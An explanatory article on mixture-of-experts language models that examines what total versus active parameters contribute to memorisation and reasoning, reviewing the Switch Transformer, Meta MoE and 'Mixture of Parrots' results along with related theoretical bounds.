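# Memorization and reasoning in mixture-of-experts models: what total and active parameters each contribute

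## Total parameters, active parameters and the question about experts

A mixture-of-experts model (MoE) is a language model that stores many more parameters than it uses on any one token. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts. A model's total parameters are all the weights it stores. Its active parameters are the weights that process a given token, and they largely determine the amount of computation. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026) lists Mixtral 8x7B, released in 2023, at 47 billion total and 13 billion active parameters, and Kimi K3, released in 2026, at 2.8 trillion and 104 billion. Between these two models, the active share fell from 28 per cent to under 4 per cent. Researchers disagree about what the weights that are inactive on most tokens contribute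 to a model's abilities.

### The layer and its router

A transformer, the kind of network behind most current language models, represents each token as a vector whose length is the model's width. The network is a stack of blocks, each with an attention layer followed by a feed-forward layer. Attention moves information between tokens by comparing a token's vector with those of other tokens and mixing in a weighted share of their contents. The feed-forward layer processes each token's vector separately. In its simplest form, it multiplies the vector by one matrix, sets the negative entries to zero and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Many recent models add a third matrix to scale the intermediate values. In a dense model, every token passes through the same feed-forward layer in each block, so the model uses every weight for every token.

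An MoE puts several feed-forward networks side by side in place of the single one. These are the experts, and a small learned function, the router, picks a few of them for each token. Attention stays as it was. Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021), in *Switch Transformers*, give the arithmetic. The router multiplies the token's vector x by a learned matrix and so obtains one score hᵢ(x) for each expert i. It then turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1:

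pᵢ(x) = exp(hᵢ(x)) / Σⱼ exp(hⱼ(x))

The layer runs only the k experts with the largest weights, which is why the scheme goes by the name of top-k routing. If T is the set of chosen experts and Eᵢ(x) the output of expert i, the output of the layer is

y = Σ pᵢ(x) Eᵢ(x), with the sum over the experts i in T.

Suppose a layer has four experts, top-2 routing and weights of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05 for some token. It computes 0.5 E₁(x) + 0.3 E₂(x) and does not run the other two experts. The next token may go to a different pair, so a batch of text can use all four. Training adjusts the router and the experts together, usually with a small penalty for sending most tokens to a few experts. Nobody assigns the experts subjects such as history or algebra, and Tao and colleagues note that useful specialisation may not appear at all.

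### Counting the weights of one layer

In an example block of width 1,024 with 64 experts and top-2 routing, each expert has three 1,024 by 1,024 matrices and attention has four. In *Mixture of Parrots*, Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues (2024) trained language models with experts of these proportions, at widths up to 1,024.

One such matrix holds 1,048,576 weights. Attention therefore has about 4.2 million weights, each expert about 3.1 million, and all 64 experts together about 201.3 million, so the block stores about 205.5 million. Each token uses attention and two experts, or about 10.5 million weights. These totals leave out the router, which has only 65,536 weights. Sparsity, the share of experts that a token leaves unused, is 62 out of 64, or about 97 per cent.

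There are two obvious ways to enlarge the block, and they do very different things:

| Block | Attention | All experts | Stored | Used per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 experts, width 1,024 | 4.2M | 201.3M | 205.5M | 10.5M |
| 128 experts, width 1,024 | 4.2M | 402.7M | 406.8M | 10.5M |
| 64 experts, width 2,048 | 16.8M | 805.3M | 822.1M | 41.9M |

Doubling the number of experts nearly doubles the stored weights but leaves attention and the work per token unchanged. Doubling the width doubles both dimensions of every matrix, so all four columns grow fourfold, including attention. A block with the old width and 260 experts would also store 822.1 million weights, but each token would still use only 10.5 million of them. Two blocks with the same total can therefore differ fourfold in computation per token and twofold in vector length.

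Adding experts is therefore a fairly clean experiment. It increases how much the feed-forward layers can store without changing the length of the vectors, the attention weights or the computation per token. However, if the training text stays the same, each expert sees less of it. With top-2 routing and tokens spread evenly, each expert receives one token in 32 when there are 64 experts, and one in 64 when there are 128.

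### Four bases of comparison

Whether an MoE is better or worse than a dense model can depend on which dense model it is compared with.

MoE models are most often compared with dense models that have the same number of active parameters. For the first block in the table, the matching dense block would have width 1,024, a feed-forward layer the size of two experts, and 10.5 million weights in total. The MoE nearly always performs better in this comparison because it has far more storage for the same computation per token. Matching total parameters instead would require a dense block with 205.5 million weights. If it kept the proportions of the smaller dense block, it would be about 4,500 wide and use nearly twenty times as much computation per token.

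Switch-Large, a model from Fedus and colleagues, does clearly better than a dense model that uses the same amount of arithmetic, but much worse than a dense model per stored parameter. It has 26 billion parameters and does the same arithmetic per sequence as T5-Large, a dense model with 0.7 billion. After 500,000 training steps, its pre-training loss (the average error in predicting missing tokens of the training text) was 1.177, well below T5-Large's 1.350. The dense T5-XXL had a lower loss, 1.095, with 11 billion parameters, fewer than half as many as Switch-Large. But T5-XXL also needs about fifteen times as much arithmetic per sequence, and it had trained on an easier version of the text that contained duplicated passages.

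Equal training compute is a third basis for comparison. Training compute is roughly the number of active parameters times the number of training tokens, so this matches the first basis when both models are trained on the same amount of text. In *Efficient Large Scale Language Modeling with Mixtures of Experts*, Artetxe, Bhosale and colleagues (2021) estimated the compute that a dense model needs to reach a given score and divided it by the compute that an MoE needs for the same score. If the dense model needs 20 units and the MoE 5, the speed-up factor is 4. They found factors of 8 to 16 on text resembling the training data. On other text, the factor was about 4 for small training budgets and about 2 for the largest. Models that do the same amount of arithmetic can still differ in memory use and running time, because an MoE must keep all its experts in memory and move tokens to them. Tao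 and colleagues use assumed figures to illustrate how a model that needs half the arithmetic might save less than a tenth of the time on poorly suited infrastructure.

The last basis for comparison is equal pre-training loss. It pairs models that predict text equally well, whatever their sizes, and compares their scores on particular tests. Jelassi and colleagues compared the same set of models in two ways. The MoEs scored lower than dense models on reasoning tests at equal total parameters, but about the same at equal loss. Similar scores at equal loss don't rule out a real gain from experts, because adding experts is one way to lower the loss.

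Someone short of memory will care about total parameters, while someone paying for computation will care about active parameters. The most direct evidence of what experts contribute comes from a series of models with the same number of active parameters but increasing numbers of experts. Comparisons on other bases help to interpret that evidence.

### Tests of recall and tests of reasoning

Recall here means answering from the weights alone, with no source text supplied. Researchers usually measure it with *TriviaQA* (Joshi, Choi and colleagues, 2017), a set of about 95,000 questions and answers collected from trivia and quiz-league websites. A typical question asks who wrote the novel *The Eagle Has Landed* (Jack Higgins). Joshi and colleagues built the set as a reading test, with about six documents per question to search for the answer. Later researchers removed the documents, which made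 it a "closed-book" test of recall. Some of the questions require more than recalling a single fact, since answering them means comparing things or combining several clues.

The standard example for reasoning is GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school maths problems commissioned from human writers. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced it. In one problem, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people, and the solver has to work out how many each person eats. Four batches make 8 dozen, which is 96 cookies, or 6 each. Problems take between two and eight such steps. Scoring usually looks only at the final number, so a solution with a flaw in the middle can still pass. Writing out the steps still matters, because when Cobbe and colleagues trained a 6-billion-parameter model to give the answer without them,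 its score dropped from 20.6 to 5.2 per cent.

Even this problem requires knowing a fact, that a dozen is twelve, and no test measures only memory or only reasoning. The distinction is least clear for a third group of tests, which many studies classify as reasoning. In WinoGrande, the model chooses which of two nouns a sentence refers back to. In HellaSwag, it chooses the most likely continuation of a short text. The AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC) consists of school science questions, many of which a pupil could answer from memory, so a result on ARC is weaker evidence about reasoning than a result on GSM8K.

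Adding experts raises total parameters but leaves active parameters unchanged. The question is whether it improves reasoning as much as it improves recall. Jelassi and colleagues concluded in 2024 that it improves reasoning much less. Experts replace only the feed-forward layers, so if adding them improved only recall, that would support the key-value memory view that a model stores its facts in those layers.

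### Early reports in 2021

Differences between tasks had turned up three years before that, in two studies that set out to measure efficiency. Fedus and colleagues, at Google, pre-trained Switch models and dense T5 models on the same text with the same computation per token. They then fine-tuned each model, that is, trained it further on examples of the task at hand. The scores on some of the tests were as follows:

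| Test | T5-Base | Switch-Base | T5-Large | Switch-Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, closed-book | 24.5 | 30.7 | 29.5 | 36.9 |
| Natural Questions, closed-book | 25.8 | 26.8 | 27.6 | 29.5 |
| Web Questions, closed-book | 26.6 | 27.4 | 27.7 | 31.3 |
| SuperGLUE (language understanding) | 75.1 | 79.5 | 82.7 | 84.7 |
| WinoGrande | 66.6 | 73.3 | 79.1 | 83.0 |
| ARC, easy set | 56.7 | 61.3 | 68.8 | 66.0 |
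| ARC, challenge set | 35.5 | 32.8 | 35.5 | 35.5 |

TriviaQA scores rose by 6 to 7 points, and ARC was the only benchmark on which an MoE sometimes did not improve. But the gains were not consistently larger on recall tests than on reasoning tests. WinoGrande improved by 6.7 points at the smaller size, while Natural Questions, a recall test, improved by 1. Fedus and colleagues interpret these results as gains on both kinds of task.

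Results from their larger model, Switch-XXL, made them more cautious. It has 395 billion parameters and uses the same amount of computation per token as T5-XXL, and they tested it after training it on about half as much text. It beat T5-XXL on all three closed-book tests, including TriviaQA (47.5 against 42.9), but scored lower on SuperGLUE (87.5 against 89.3). On a hard test of inference between sentences, however, it scored 65.7, compared with 49.4 for the best earlier system. They concluded that better pre-training currently carried over "better to knowledge-based tasks, than reasoning-tasks".

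They also plotted scores against pre-training loss. At equal loss, the Switch models tended to do better than dense ones on TriviaQA, while the dense models often did better on SuperGLUE, mainly at the largest sizes. Fedus and colleagues warned that confirming the pattern would take more runs than they could do. Two of their MoEs showed a similar pattern. Switch-C, with 1.6 trillion parameters, had about the same loss as Switch-XXL, which has a quarter as many parameters but does several times the computation per token. On SQuAD, a reading test that supplies the passage, Switch-C scored 87.7 and Switch-XXL 89.6. Fedus and colleagues described how scores depend on parameters and computation as "poorly understood".

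Artetxe and colleagues, at Meta AI, avoided fine-tuning in their main comparison. They trained dense models of up to 13 billion parameters and MoEs of up to 1.1 trillion, each on 300 billion tokens. The MoEs had 512 experts in every second layer and used top-2 routing. The largest MoE took somewhat more training compute than the 6.7-billion-parameter dense model they compared it with. It scored higher on all six tests, but the margins varied widely. It scored 78.6 against 70.2 on HellaSwag, 66.4 against 64.7 on WinoGrande, and 88.0 against 87.5 on ReCoRD, which asks for a missing name in a news passage.

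Their text-prediction results were just as uneven. On Wikipedia, the MoE cut perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 9.22 to 6.65. On a collection of maths exercises, it fell only from 7.66 to 7.63. Artetxe and colleagues attributed this contrast to how close each text was to the training data. Gains were largest on text close to that data, which included Wikipedia, and the maths exercises were far from it. The contrast may therefore not reflect a difference between facts and reasoning.

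Fine-tuning hurt Artetxe and colleagues' MoEs on some tasks. On HellaSwag, the 207-billion-parameter MoE fell from 70.5 to 42.2, while the dense model of similar compute rose from 58.4 to 74.1. These results are a reason for caution about any comparison made after fine-tuning, including the Switch results, although Fedus and colleagues adjusted their procedure to limit overfitting in the experts. Artetxe and colleagues wrote that the factors that make some tasks more favourable to MoEs "remain unclear". Their tests included neither closed-book questions nor maths word problems.

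## A proof that experts can store examples but cannot replace width

Neither the Google study nor the Meta study from 2021 could explain why experts helped more on some tasks than on others. Jelassi and colleagues offered an explanation in an October 2024 paper, which they presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference the following year. In the theoretical part, they proved that a single-layer transformer that is too narrow cannot solve a certain graph problem, however many experts it has. They also proved that a single-layer model with experts can memorise random examples by dividing them among the experts, with far fewer active parameters than a dense model needs for the same examples.

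### The length-2 path problem

A graph consists of points, called vertices, and edges that join some pairs of them. In the length-2 path problem, the model has to decide whether a source vertex s and a destination vertex d both share an edge with some third vertex. If the vertices are airports and the edges are direct flights, the question is whether a passenger can fly from s to d with exactly one change. Jelassi and colleagues use this problem to represent reasoning because a limit on it also applies to harder problems, such as finding shortest paths, detecting cycles and checking whether two vertices are connected.

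The model receives the graph as a sequence of N tokens, most of which stand for possible edges, and gives its answer at the last token. The layer has width m and H attention heads, which are separate copies of the attention mechanism, and each head collects information from the whole sequence into one vector for the last token. A router then sends the combined result to one of K experts. Numbers inside the model have a precision of order log N bits. If a model of this kind solves the problem on every graph with |V| vertices, then

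mH = Ω(|V| / log N)

The symbol Ω means "at least some fixed positive constant times". A larger graph therefore requires a wider model or more heads. K does not appear in the formula, so adding experts does not help meet this requirement.

### The argument from communication

The proof adapts one for ordinary transformers from *Understanding Transformer Reasoning Capabilities via Graph Algorithms* (Sanford, Fatemi and colleagues, 2024). It uses a result from communication complexity, the study of how many bits two people must exchange to compute something when each has only part of the input.

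In the set disjointness problem, Alice and Bob each have a list of r zeros and ones, and they want to know whether both lists have a 1 in the same position. Any fixed procedure for solving it needs at least r bits of messages in the worst case. The length-2 path problem is the same problem in another form. Alice's list records which vertices have an edge to s, Bob's records which have an edge to d, and if both lists have a 1 for the same vertex, the path can run through it.

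Now suppose that a one-layer transformer solves the path problem, and that Alice and Bob each have a copy of it. Alice knows the tokens for the edges at s and Bob knows those for the edges at d. At the last token, the output of an attention head is a weighted average of vectors from all the tokens. If token i has attention score aᵢ and contributes the vector vᵢ, the head computes

(Σ exp(aᵢ) vᵢ) / (Σ exp(aᵢ))

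Both sums split into a part from Alice's tokens, a part from Bob's, and a part from tokens they both know. For each head, Alice sends Bob the weighted average over her own tokens, which is a vector of m numbers, and one more number for its total weight. Bob combines these with his own part, runs the rest of the model and reads off the answer.

Alice has sent H(m + 1) numbers of order log N bits each. Since disjointness on |V| positions requires about |V| bits, mH log N must be at least a constant times |V|, and dividing by log N gives the bound.

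Bob runs the router and the chosen expert only after receiving Alice's message, and he needs no further communication to do so. Alice would therefore have to send the same number of bits even if Bob could choose from a million experts, each of any size.

### A dense model that is wide enough

Jelassi and colleagues also construct a dense model that solves the problem with one head and width |V|. It reserves one coordinate of the vector for each vertex. A token for an edge between vertex i and either s or d becomes a vector with a 1 in coordinate i and zeros elsewhere. Tokens for missing edges become zero vectors. Attention gives every token equal weight, so it averages these vectors.

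Suppose there are three vertices between s and d, that s has edges to vertices 1 and 3, and that d has edges to vertices 2 and 3. The vectors then add up to (1, 1, 2), and the average is this vector divided by the number of tokens. The third coordinate is twice as large as it would be with a single edge, so there is a path through vertex 3. The feed-forward layer only has to check whether any coordinate exceeds the single-edge value.

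With one head, a width of |V| is enough, but a width well below |V| / log N is too small. The two bounds differ by only a factor of log N.

### The comparison at equal total parameters

Jelassi and colleagues use these two results to compare a dense model with an MoE that has the same total parameters. A dense layer of width m_d has on the order of m_d² weights, and an MoE of width m_s with K experts has on the order of K m_s², so the totals are equal when m_s is m_d / √K. If the dense model has width |V|, just enough for the construction above, the MoE has width |V| / √K. This falls below |V| / log N once there are more than about (log N)² experts.

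For a graph with 1,000 vertices, the dense model is 1,000 wide and has about 1,000,000 weights. An MoE of the same size with 100 experts is only 100 wide, because 100 × 100² is also 1,000,000. The corollary leaves out the constants that determine whether that is too narrow. If the sequence has about 2,000 tokens, one for each possible edge to s or d, the MoE's width falls between the values of |V| / log N for base-2 logarithms (about 91) and natural logarithms (about 132).

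*Separations in the Representational Capabilities of Transformers and Recurrent Architectures* (Bhattamishra, Hahn and colleagues, 2024) gives a more explicit count. It shows that Alice and Bob can compute the output of any one-layer transformer by exchanging 3m(p + log N)H bits, where m is the width, p is the number of bits in each stored number, N is the number of tokens and H is the number of heads. With one head, 11-bit numbers and 2,000 tokens, this is about 66m bits, which is below the required 1,000 only if the width is 15 or less. An MoE with 1,000,000 weights would become that narrow at about 4,400 experts, so this count does not rule out the model with 100 experts. The corollary describes what happens as graphs grow and gives no usable limit for a model of a particular size. It also assumes that the number of heads stays fixed, although the bound restricts the product of width and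 heads.

### Memorising random examples

The memorisation task has no pattern to discover. There are n sequences of random vectors of length m, each with an arbitrary label of +1 or −1, and the model must return the right label for every sequence. Jelassi and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 0.99 over the random vectors, some one-layer MoE can do this with about

n/K + Km active parameters and n + Km total parameters,

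leaving out constants and logarithmic factors.

In the construction, attention first averages the vectors of a sequence into one. The router uses only the signs of the first log₂ K coordinates of that average. With eight experts it uses three signs, and each of the eight possible combinations selects a different expert. All combinations are equally likely, so each expert receives about n/K of the examples and, with high probability, no more than twice that. An expert has to memorise only its share, and a theorem that Daniely proved in 2020 implies that about n/(mK) hidden units are enough. Each unit has about m weights, so the expert needs about n/K weights. The Km term is the router's matrix, which has m weights per expert and is active for every input.

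With a million examples, vectors of length 100 and K = 100 experts, each expert needs about 10,000 weights and the router needs another 10,000, so about 20,000 weights are active for any one example. This choice of K gives the fewest active weights for these figures. With 50 experts each expert has more to memorise, and with 200 the router is larger, so the active count rises to about 25,000 in both cases.

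A dense model needs about 1,000,000 weights for the same task, all of them active. There are 2ⁿ ways to label n examples, and the model must be able to produce each labeling with some setting of its weights. A model with W weights of c bits each has at most 2^(cW) settings, so cW must be at least n, and W at least n/c. For a million examples and 16-bit weights, the minimum is 62,500 weights. The round figure of 1,000,000 leaves out the factor of 1/c, just as the figure of 20,000 leaves out the factors on the MoE's side.

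The factors on the MoE's side are much larger. Jelassi and colleagues' full formula for the width of an expert contains the term 8 log⁴(m − log K), which is about 3,400 in this example. With that term included, the proof uses experts of about 34 million weights, more than the dense minimum. The proof guarantees a saving only when the number of experts is much larger than this term, which also requires more examples. The calculation of 20,000 against 1,000,000 shows how the two requirements scale, and a trained model might need far fewer weights than the proof uses.

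By the same counting argument, an MoE needs at least n/c total weights to memorise n arbitrary labels, so experts save computation but not storage. This minimum does not depend on which layers contain the weights, so it is not evidence that a trained model keeps its facts in the feed-forward layers. The theorem proves only that suitable weights exist. Jelassi and colleagues choose the routing rule themselves, for random inputs that divide evenly, whereas a real model has to learn its router on text that is far from random.

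### Where the limit lies

The graph bound holds for any function the model applies after attention. Bob could replace the experts with one enormous dense feed-forward layer, or with a lookup table for every possible input, and the argument would not change. The model is limited by how much information attention can bring to the last token. The bound therefore does not show that feed-forward layers are bad at reasoning, or that sparse ones are worse than dense ones.

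It also follows that a dense model of the same small width fails. The bound for MoEs extends the one that Sanford and colleagues had proved for dense transformers by adding a router. An MoE of width |V| can solve the problem as the dense model does, for instance if all its experts are copies of the dense feed-forward layer. On their conference poster, Jelassi and colleagues compare the two models on this basis. Both need the same order of computation, but the MoE stores K times as many weights, and the extra weights don't help it solve this problem.

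The MoE does worse in the corollary only because matching total parameters forces it to be narrower. If active parameters are matched instead, the theory predicts that extra experts will greatly improve memorisation but make no difference to the graph problem. Jelassi and colleagues tested whether trained models with many layers behave the same way.

### More layers and written-out steps

Language models have dozens of layers, and a second layer is enough to remove the obstacle in this problem. Bhattamishra and colleagues prove that two-layer transformers can solve set disjointness with a width that grows only logarithmically with the length of the input, while one-layer transformers need a size that grows linearly. In the first layer, each vertex's token on Alice's side can attend to the token for the same vertex on Bob's side, and the feed-forward layer can record whether both edges exist.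 These checks can all run in parallel. In the second layer, the last token only has to detect whether any check succeeded, so no single vector has to hold Alice's whole list.

Harder graph problems need more layers, but the number grows slowly. Sanford and colleagues show that transformers whose depth grows as log N can decide whether a graph is connected, with a width of only N^ε for any fixed ε above zero. They also prove that transformers of such widths cannot do it with fewer layers if a well-known but unproven conjecture about parallel computation is true. Like the one-layer proof, their proofs let the feed-forward layers compute any function, so the same limits apply to models with experts. Adding experts cannot make up for missing layers or missing width.

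*Depth-Width Tradeoffs for Transformers on Graph Tasks* (Yehudai, Sanford and colleagues, 2025) proves a lower bound on width that also applies to deeper transformers. The task is to find two vertices with edges in both directions between them. For a graph with n vertices and a transformer with width m, p-bit numbers, H attention heads and L layers, the bound is mpHL = Ω(n). The proof doesn't rely on a conjecture, and it again allows any feed-forward layer. If precision and the number of heads grow only logarithmically and width grows as the square root of n, depth must also grow roughly as the square root of n.

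However, this bound depends on an unusual input format. Each token is a whole row of the graph's adjacency matrix, a list of n zeros and ones that shows which vertices a given vertex is connected to. A narrow model has to discard part of that list as soon as it reads the token. Tokens of ordinary text contain much less information. Yehudai and colleagues also find that if no vertex has more than D edges, one layer with a width of order D log n is enough. They call communication bounds of the earlier kind brittle, since a slight increase in width can break them.

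Written-out reasoning steps also weaken the one-layer bound, which applies to a single pass through the model. A language model solving a maths problem usually writes many tokens before it answers, each needing another pass. Bhattamishra and colleagues show that one layer of logarithmic width can look up the symbol at any given position in a sequence. A narrow model could therefore go through the vertices one by one, look up the two possible edges of each, and write down the result. For 1,000 vertices, it would need about 1,000 steps instead of a vector with 1,000 coordinates. The steps must record intermediate results, because Sanford and colleagues' conditional bound on depth still holds when the model has many blank tokens to compute on.

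After these relaxations, the proofs still establish a general restriction, but not a particular minimum width. Experts do not increase the amount of information that attention can move between tokens in a layer. If a task depends on moving more, the model needs more width, heads, layers or written steps. The proofs do not show how often maths word problems and similar tests reach this limit, and a problem with five quantities and eight steps has little in common with a search for a match among thousands of vertices.

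### Combining experts

The memorisation proof uses experts only as separate stores, which the model reads one at a time. Later theory shows that experts can do more when a token passes through several of them.

*The power of fine-grained experts* (Boix-Adsera and Rigollet, 2025) studies layers that use several small experts per token instead of one large one. In its example, questions cover three topics in three languages, and each expert is just large enough to handle one kind of thing. A layer that uses one expert per token needs nine experts, one for each pairing of topic and language. If each token uses two, the layer needs only six, three for the topics and three for the languages, because different pairings can share experts.

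Boix-Adsera and Rigollet's theorem concerns how many different sets of experts a layer can use. A layer that uses one of four experts has four such sets, while a layer that uses four of 16 has the same sparsity but 1,820 sets. They prove that a layer with many sets can compute some functions that a layer with far fewer sets and the same number of active parameters cannot even approximate. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model from 2024, uses eight of 256 routed experts in a layer, which gives more than 400 trillion possible sets. Boix-Adsera and Rigollet estimate that a layer using one expert at a time would need on the order of 100 trillion experts to imitate such a layer.

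Experts can also work one after another. In *On the Expressive Power of Mixture-of-Experts for Structured Complex Tasks*, Wang and E (2025) prove that a stack of MoE layers with E experts in each, and depth proportional to L, can approximate functions with Eᴸ separate pieces, although it has only on the order of L × E experts. The function must break down into L parts, each of which depends on its own portion of the input. In a small test on a function with nine pieces, they compared a network with two layers of three experts to one with a single layer of six. With 16 hidden units per expert, the two networks' errors were about equal. With 128, the two-layer network's error was 0.0000026 and the single-layer network's was 0.000046, about 18 times as large.

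These results count against a strict division in which experts store items and the rest of the network does the reasoning. A sequence of experts can carry out a computation in stages and reuse the same parts in many combinations. But the two papers do not change the graph bound, because their networks contain no attention and compute functions of a single vector, which Bob could already do without communicating. Wang and E's theorem also requires a minimum width, since the number of hidden units in each expert must grow as E² in the general case. They leave open whether training would find the solutions they construct.

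*A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers* (2026) does include attention, but only in a single layer and for an artificial language built from templates. In that setting, the router can send each task to its own expert, whose size must grow with the task's complexity. An extension to deeper models is so far only a proposal, in which successive layers would route the intermediate steps of a chain of reasoning to different experts.

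## Small and mid-sized models trained with more and more experts

The proofs show what a model could do with suitable weights, but not whether training finds those weights. To test whether trained models also gain more in recall than in reasoning, Jelassi and colleagues first used two artificial tasks, memorising a phone book and finding the shortest path through a graph. They then pre-trained two collections of language models, one on general text and one on maths. Each experiment compares dense models of several widths with MoEs in which the number of experts grows while the number of active parameters stays fixed.

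### Memorising a phone book

Each entry in the phone book pairs a five-letter name with an eight-digit number, for example "mqtra" with 40718263. No name or number occurs twice, and a name gives no clue to its number, so a model can answer only from its weights. A guess would be right about once in 100 million attempts. Eight random digits carry about 27 bits of information, so recalling a million entries means storing about 27 million bits.

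Jelassi and colleagues trained 12-layer models of two published designs, the dense Mistral and the MoE Mixtral, which differ only in the router and the experts. The dense models were 256, 512 or 1,024 wide. The MoEs were 256 or 512 wide and had 8, 16, 32 or 64 experts per layer, with top-2 routing. The phone books came in seven sizes, from 100,000 to 3 million entries, and the models went through them between 2 and 15 times in training. The researchers then tested each model on 1,000 names from its book and counted an answer as correct only if all eight digits were right. They defined a model's capacity as the size of the largest book on which it got at least 90 per cent of the answers right.

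Memorisation capacity followed total parameters. An MoE could memorise about as large a book as a dense model with the same total number of parameters, even when each token used only 2 of 64 experts. The MoEs did this with far less computation per token, whereas earlier studies had generally found them to be worse than dense models of the same total size, as Switch-Large was compared with T5-XXL.

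Jelassi and colleagues add that an MoE with 42 million active parameters outperformed a dense model with ten times as many parameters, or about 420 million. However, the largest dense model in the published set-up, with 12 layers and a width of 1,024, has only about 88 million. Either the comparison used a model missing from the list of sizes or one of the figures is wrong. The general finding does not depend on this example.

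The measure is also coarse. The next size after the book of 100,000 entries is 500,000, and no model could score above 3 million, so two models with the same result could differ considerably in how much they can store. The result supports the claim that capacity is about the same, but it does not show that a weight in an expert stores exactly as much as a weight in a dense model.

The MoE and the dense model of the same total size stored about the same number of phone numbers, although the MoE has a much larger share of its weights in the feed-forward layers. With four attention matrices and three feed-forward matrices of equal size per layer, the dense model has only 43 per cent of its weights there, while an MoE with 64 experts has about 98 per cent. If only feed-forward weights could store phone numbers, and all of them did so equally well, the MoE should hold more than twice as many entries.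 So either attention weights help with storage or experts use their weights less efficiently, perhaps because the router divides the entries unevenly. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

### Finding shortest paths

In the reasoning task, the model reads a list of all the edges in a graph, followed by a query that names two vertices. It then has to write out a shortest path between them, one vertex at a time. Jelassi and colleagues trained the same kinds of 12-layer models on a million random graphs and tested them on 1,000 new ones, so a model could not succeed by recalling an answer from training. Their main results are for graphs with 50 vertices. Training penalised mistakes only in the path, not in predicting the list of edges.

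Here accuracy rose mainly with active parameters. Dense models improved steadily as they became wider, while MoEs of a given width gained little from more experts. Jelassi and colleagues write in one place that accuracy does not improve with more experts, and in others that the improvement is limited or inconsistent. The results support a small, irregular benefit more clearly than no benefit.

An answer was marked correct only if the whole path matched the stored one. This rule would reject a valid answer if the graph had two equally short paths and the model gave the one that wasn't stored. Such rejections would lower the scores of dense models and MoEs alike, so they are unlikely to explain the difference between them.

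The connection with the theory is looser than Jelassi and colleagues suggest. They write that the results corroborate their proof that a reasoning task can require a minimum width. But in the proof's construction, a single layer of width 50 is enough to find a path of length 2 in a graph with 50 vertices, and the narrowest trained model had 12 layers of width 256. Finding a whole shortest path is harder, but the proof gives no minimum width that would rule out a model of this size. The experiment shows the predicted pattern, in which width helps and experts do not, at sizes where the proven limit does not apply, so something else must contribute to it. Wider models may learn the procedure more easily, for instance, or benefit from the extra computation per token.

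### Pre-training on general text and on maths

Phone books and random graphs have little in common with ordinary language, so the pre-training experiments provide stronger evidence. Jelassi and colleagues used 20-layer models in these experiments. The dense models ranged in width from 256 to 4,096 and the MoEs from 256 to 1,024. The MoEs had 8 to 64 experts and used two per token, which gave three series of models with 18, 58 and 200 million active parameters. The largest models had 2.1 billion parameters in total. One additional MoE, 256 wide with 256 experts, had roughly as many total parameters as a dense model eight times as wide.

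All models were trained on 63 billion tokens, with the same learning rate and batch size. The general collection consisted mainly of educational web pages (37 billion tokens), synthetic textbooks and stories (14 billion) and Wikipedia (12 billion, from three passes). The maths collection consisted mainly of Proof-Pile 2 (55 billion tokens), which combines scientific papers, mathematical web pages and code. The maths collection also included generated exercises and several sets of problems with worked solutions.

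Jelassi and colleagues tested the models on 19 benchmarks in three groups:

- World knowledge: five sets of questions answered without documents, including TriviaQA and Natural Questions. One question asks which Lloyd Webber musical opened in the US on 10 December 1993 (*Sunset Boulevard*).
- Commonsense: nine multiple-choice tests, including HellaSwag, WinoGrande and ARC. One item asks where Sammy might go if he wants to be where the people are (populated areas).
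- Maths: five tests, including GSM8K and MATH, a set of competition problems. One problem gives a number n that leaves remainder 2 when divided by 7 and asks for the remainder of (n + 2)(n + 4)(n + 6). The three factors leave remainders 4, 6 and 1, whose product is 24, so the answer is 3.

Jelassi and colleagues used the first two groups of tests for the models trained on general text and the third for those trained on maths. They published graphs of the average score for each group and the scores on each test, but no tables, so the direction of each comparison is clearer than the exact number of points gained.

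### What more experts gain on each basis of comparison

World knowledge behaved like the phone book. When Jelassi and colleagues plotted scores against total parameters, the lines for the dense models and all three series of MoEs nearly coincided. For reasoning, the conclusion depends on what the comparison holds equal:

| Basis of comparison | World knowledge | Commonsense and maths |
|---|---|---|
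| More experts, same active parameters | Scores keep rising | Limited gains that level off |
| Same total parameters | MoEs about equal to dense models | MoEs below dense models |
| Same perplexity | MoEs above dense models | MoEs about equal to dense models |

The first row concerns the decision to add experts to a model whose computation per token is fixed. In the abstract, Jelassi and colleagues write that reasoning capabilities "saturate" as the number of experts grows, meaning that the first additional experts help and later ones add less and less. This claim is weaker than saying that experts do not help at all, and weaker than the theorem on the graph problem, in which additional experts do not change the width a model needs.

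The last row of the table is another reason to think that experts help reasoning at equal active parameters. Suppose a dense model has a perplexity of 12 and an MoE with the same active parameters has 10. If models with equal perplexity do equally well on maths, the MoE should score as well as a larger dense model that also reaches 10. Jelassi and colleagues confirm that MoEs reach a given perplexity with fewer active parameters than dense models. Their own results therefore imply that experts improve reasoning for a given amount of computation per token, as long as adding them keeps lowering perplexity.

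The claim is that, at equal total parameters, a wider dense model reasons better than a narrower MoE. This does not mean that removing some of an MoE's experts would improve it.

The equal-total comparison also gave the dense models much more computation, since both kinds of model trained on 63 billion tokens. *Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource* (2025) holds training compute constant as well. In one series of experiments, all the models have about 6.5 billion total parameters but differ in the share that is active. With the same compute, a model with 9 per cent of its weights active could train on 605 billion tokens, and one with 53 per cent active could train on 130 billion. Prediction error was lowest with about 20 per cent active. This series measures how well the models predict text, not how well they reason. But it shows that a mixture-of-experts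 model's disadvantage at equal total parameters and equal data can disappear when it trains on more data with the same compute as the dense model.

The commonsense results are the hardest to interpret. On Jelassi and colleagues' conference poster, the scale for the average score is marked from 39 to 53 per cent, compared with 2 to 44 per cent for maths. Guessing would score about 30 per cent, since the questions offer between two and five options. A small difference in the average could come from one or two of the nine tests. Several of the tests, such as ARC and SciQ, also contain many questions about scientific facts. If adding experts mainly improved factual recall, scores on these tests should rise too, and the average would be a poor measure of reasoning alone.

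Conversely, two of the five world-knowledge tests also require reasoning. HotpotQA and ComplexWebQuestions contain questions whose answers require combining several facts, and a model might know each fact but still fail to connect them. The two groups therefore differ in how much they test knowledge and reasoning, rather than each testing only one. The maths tests represent reasoning more clearly than the commonsense tests do.

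### Accuracy on training problems and on new ones

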